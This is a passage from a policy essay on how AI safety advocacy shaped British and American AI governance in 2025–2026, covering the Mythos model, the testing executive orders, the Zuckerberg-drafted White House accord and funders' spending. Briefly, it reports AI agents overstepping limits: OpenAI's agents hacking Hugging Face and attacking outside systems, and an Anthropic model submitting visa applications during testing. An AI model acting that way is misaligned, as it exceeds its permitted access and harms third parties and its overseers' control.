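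The British institute kept more of its standing. It passed from a Conservative government to a Labour one, and Andy Burnham inherited it when he became prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that, earlier in 2026, the institute was the only organisation outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, so the article's praise for the institute comes partly from inside the field. But Anthropic would have had little reason to share the models with a government that had no experienced testers.

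Both institutes survived, which supports the preparation account but does not prove it. Britain built its institute within months once it wanted one, so it might have been able to do the same in 2026. The institutes were also easy to keep because neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

Rishi Sunak now treats the British institute as a reason not to legislate. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because companies such as OpenAI were working well with the testers in London. Olson thinks his view has softened considerably since 2023, but he was already against rushing to regulate then. He was working for Anthropic by the time he spoke to her. If other politicians reason as he does, the institute, the safety movement's most durable achievement, may be making binding rules less likely.

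Trump eased the export controls on AI chips, the policy that former CSET staff had most clearly influenced. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but the EU had not had a comparable change of government, and a law is harder to undo than an executive order.

### Whether advocates moved too early

In December 2024, after Trump's election but before the repeal, Leicht argued that safety advocates had used their policy window too early. They were asking for rules about systems nobody had built yet, so they had to describe frightening scenarios to justify them. Biological weapons made the danger easy to imagine, but when evidence suggested that current models added little to that risk, the advocates who had relied on this example lost credibility. Such rules also impose paperwork immediately, while their benefit is preventing a disaster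 that might never have happened.

Leicht thought the advocates had also lost support because of their allies. To save the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, they had to defend the whole Act alongside civil society groups whose demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, and critics could easily accuse the union of wanting to slow AI down for its own reasons. The bill's opponents mostly stayed hostile even after its sponsor made concessions. They had also got to know each other, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time.

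He would have put the effort into the safety institutes. Hardly anyone loses money when a government founds an institute, and its staff can build a reputation before the next crisis. His argument already accounted for the institutes lasting, so their survival doesn't refute his pessimism, and the events of 2025 mostly supported him.

But the institutes came out of the same campaigning that Leicht criticised, and without the early warnings there might have been no institutes to protect. Companies and investors also had reasons to fight costly rules, and would probably have organised against the first serious bill whenever it came. Leicht says his case is weaker if AI's dangers arrive in sudden jumps.

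### An order signed at the second attempt

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that about 50 companies had access and that the White House opposed extending it to 120. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. By early May the administration was discussing a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models, which CAISI would review.

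Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an executive order, according to Fortune (2026). It would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, as reportedly did Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement wanted the tests to be mandatory.

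The White House called off the order's signing ceremony on 21 May about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had recently left as Trump's AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order too. One source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", but the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was about as mild as such an order could be. Leicht was right to expect strong opposition, although this campaign took only a few well-placed people and hardly any organisation.

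Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* is that the 90-day period was cut to 30 days. Under the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then share such a model with the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

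Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntary character a "fiction". Both had a point. Most leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order largely extended existing practice to more agencies, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains. But the government could also coerce companies without the order. That same month, according to the Brennan Center (2026), it briefly banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.

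### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

By late September officials had to worry about what AI systems might do on their own, as well as how hackers might use them. OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 29 September, while Trump was meeting technology executives at the White House, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems.

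That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but contains no penalties or deadlines. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes the president calling the accord "morally binding" and praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

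The idea was Zuckerberg's, as Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the meeting with Trump. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, adds that Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

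No case of a company head drafting a government's AI safety policy is better documented. Zuckerberg had helped stop the first version of the executive order four months earlier, and Meta had opposed SB 1047. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, a critic would still have to show that the accord moved policy away from the public interest. The companies agreed to more than the government had asked of them in 2025, but perhaps less than officials would otherwise have demanded after such incidents. There is no public evidence that officials were about to demand more. Vance said that day that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

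In October Trump put a "Super Intelligence Force" in charge of the subject, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. An Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing prompted its first action, as Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It told companies to report such incidents. On 3 December, after it had met the companies, the White House published their deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

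- **31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **31 January 2027:** each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are still voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish their work.

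### What 2026 took from 2023

Nearly everything in these measures resembles something that safety researchers or governments had proposed earlier.

| Measure in 2026 | Earlier version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Companies' promise of early access to Sunak in 2023; testing agreements with the American institute from 2024 | The order concentrates on hacking ability and sets a limit of 30 days |
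| External auditors | Muehlhauser's list of April 2023; SB 1047 | Companies volunteer |
| Incident reports | Muehlhauser's list; SB 53 | A federal task force asks for them |
| Definition of the models that matter | 10²⁶ training operations in Biden's order | A classified test of what the model can do |
| Public promises at the White House | The voluntary commitments of July 2023 | Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026 |

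The resemblance is weaker evidence of the safety movement's influence than it looks. The head of any listed company deals with outside auditors and board committees, so Zuckerberg could have thought of them without a think tank. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies' financial reporting. The NSA's test also drops the compute threshold, the most distinctive technical idea the movement's researchers had contributed.

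It is also hard to find people from the movement among the officials. Stan names five officials at the December meeting, and none came from CSET, RAND or Horizon. One of them, Scott Kupor, had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The only link anyone has pointed to between the movement and the order's drafting is slight. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that the order's testing period resembled a proposal by Frazier and Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House. Frazier once held a fellowship at the Tarbell Center, which Open Philanthropy funded, but this hardly shows that a donor was behind the order.

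CAISI is the main exception. When officials wanted to test new models in May 2026, the office had been doing so for almost two years, and companies were used to working with it. Outside government, a researcher from an organisation supported by the movement's largest funder helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. So the institutions and expertise mattered in 2026, but mostly in carrying out other people's decisions.

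### Why officials changed their minds

The administration gave national security as its reason for the June order. The text refers to "new national security considerations" and mostly deals with defending computer systems. Sacks wrote that officials had agreed the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and gave Mythos as an example, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. The White House's science office denied that it was overseeing all new models. Journalists explained the change of policy in a similar way. The Week's *AI* attributes it to three developments, of which Mythos was the first, and *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired the first draft.

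This is better evidence than 2023 that shocks change policy. The president and his party were the same as in 2025, when they had mocked concern about safety, yet the policy changed within weeks of a leap in capability. Sacks had also left his post, and Trump's own voters were growing angry about data centres, but neither explains why the new policy was about hacking.

Mythos also differed from ChatGPT in that officials could test its dangers directly. In 2023 ministers could see that a chatbot was impressive, but they needed advisers to tell them what its successors might do. In 2026 the NSA could run Mythos on real software and see what it found. This matters for all three accounts, because officials who can check a danger for themselves depend less on advisers, whether we regard those advisers as well prepared or as bought.

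Still, Anthropic both built the model and warned people about it. A company less worried about safety might have released Mythos without restrictions, and officials might then have learned of its abilities from an attack. If the safety movement influenced the events of 2026, it may have been mainly through the culture of a company that some of the movement's members had founded. Officials are unlikely to credit the movement, since several of them use "doomer" as an insult, so their silence about it is not much evidence either way.

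The prediction that attention would fade between shocks was only partly right. Congress called somewhat fewer witnesses to hearings on AI in 2025 than in 2023, but the number of AI lobbyists kept rising. Biden's order ended because he left office, not because everyone had lost interest. A shock can bring a danger to a president's attention, but it doesn't determine the response. Biden required companies to report, while Trump asked them to cooperate voluntarily.

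### More money and more policy

Coefficient Giving, the safety movement's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has also sped up its decisions. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

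A critic might put these figures beside the new federal measures and conclude that the money bought them:

| Year | Committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building | Federal policy on powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | Companies must report training runs and safety tests |
| 2025 | $351 million | Trump repeals the duty and renames the institute |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Voluntary tests, then an accord with auditors |

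But the spending doubled in the year when policy moved furthest from what the movement wanted. In 2026 both increased. The funder says it is spending faster because AI is advancing quickly and may transform the world within a few years, and because it expects other donors to arrive soon. The same advances alarmed the White House, so they may explain both increases. Policy could also be driving the spending, since six companies that have promised to hire auditors will need organisations able to do the auditing.

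The timing also weakens the critic's conclusion. A research group that wins a grant in August has barely begun hiring by the end of September, so most of the new money came too late to affect the accord. The totals don't show how much the funder spends on policy, and nobody has reported a grantee supplying text for the 2026 measures as RAND did for Biden's order.

Coefficient Giving wants more influence in Washington and has hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to build a policy team there. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney expects long periods in which little happens and then sudden changes after a cyberattack or some other alarm, much as Kingdon described. He wants legislators to have well-tested proposals, complete with legal language, "on the shelf" by then. He also wants support from both parties, so that one administration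 does not gut what another has built.

This is the 2015 strategy, updated with the lessons of 2025. It also implies that too few policies are ready for use, eleven years after Open Philanthropy's first grant in the field. Watney warns that without such preparation, the choices in a crisis will include panic and "industry-written rules". The latter phrase fairly describes an accord that Meta's chief executive drafted.

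Watney's most modest request is funding for CAISI, the office that survived. He estimates that it would need about $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in Trump's AI plan, and blames inertia and low political interest for the lack of money. Coefficient Giving has meanwhile approved its largest AI safety grant, for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whom Britain's institute had hired as its chief scientist. The grant is $160 million, almost twice what Watney estimates CAISI needs each year.
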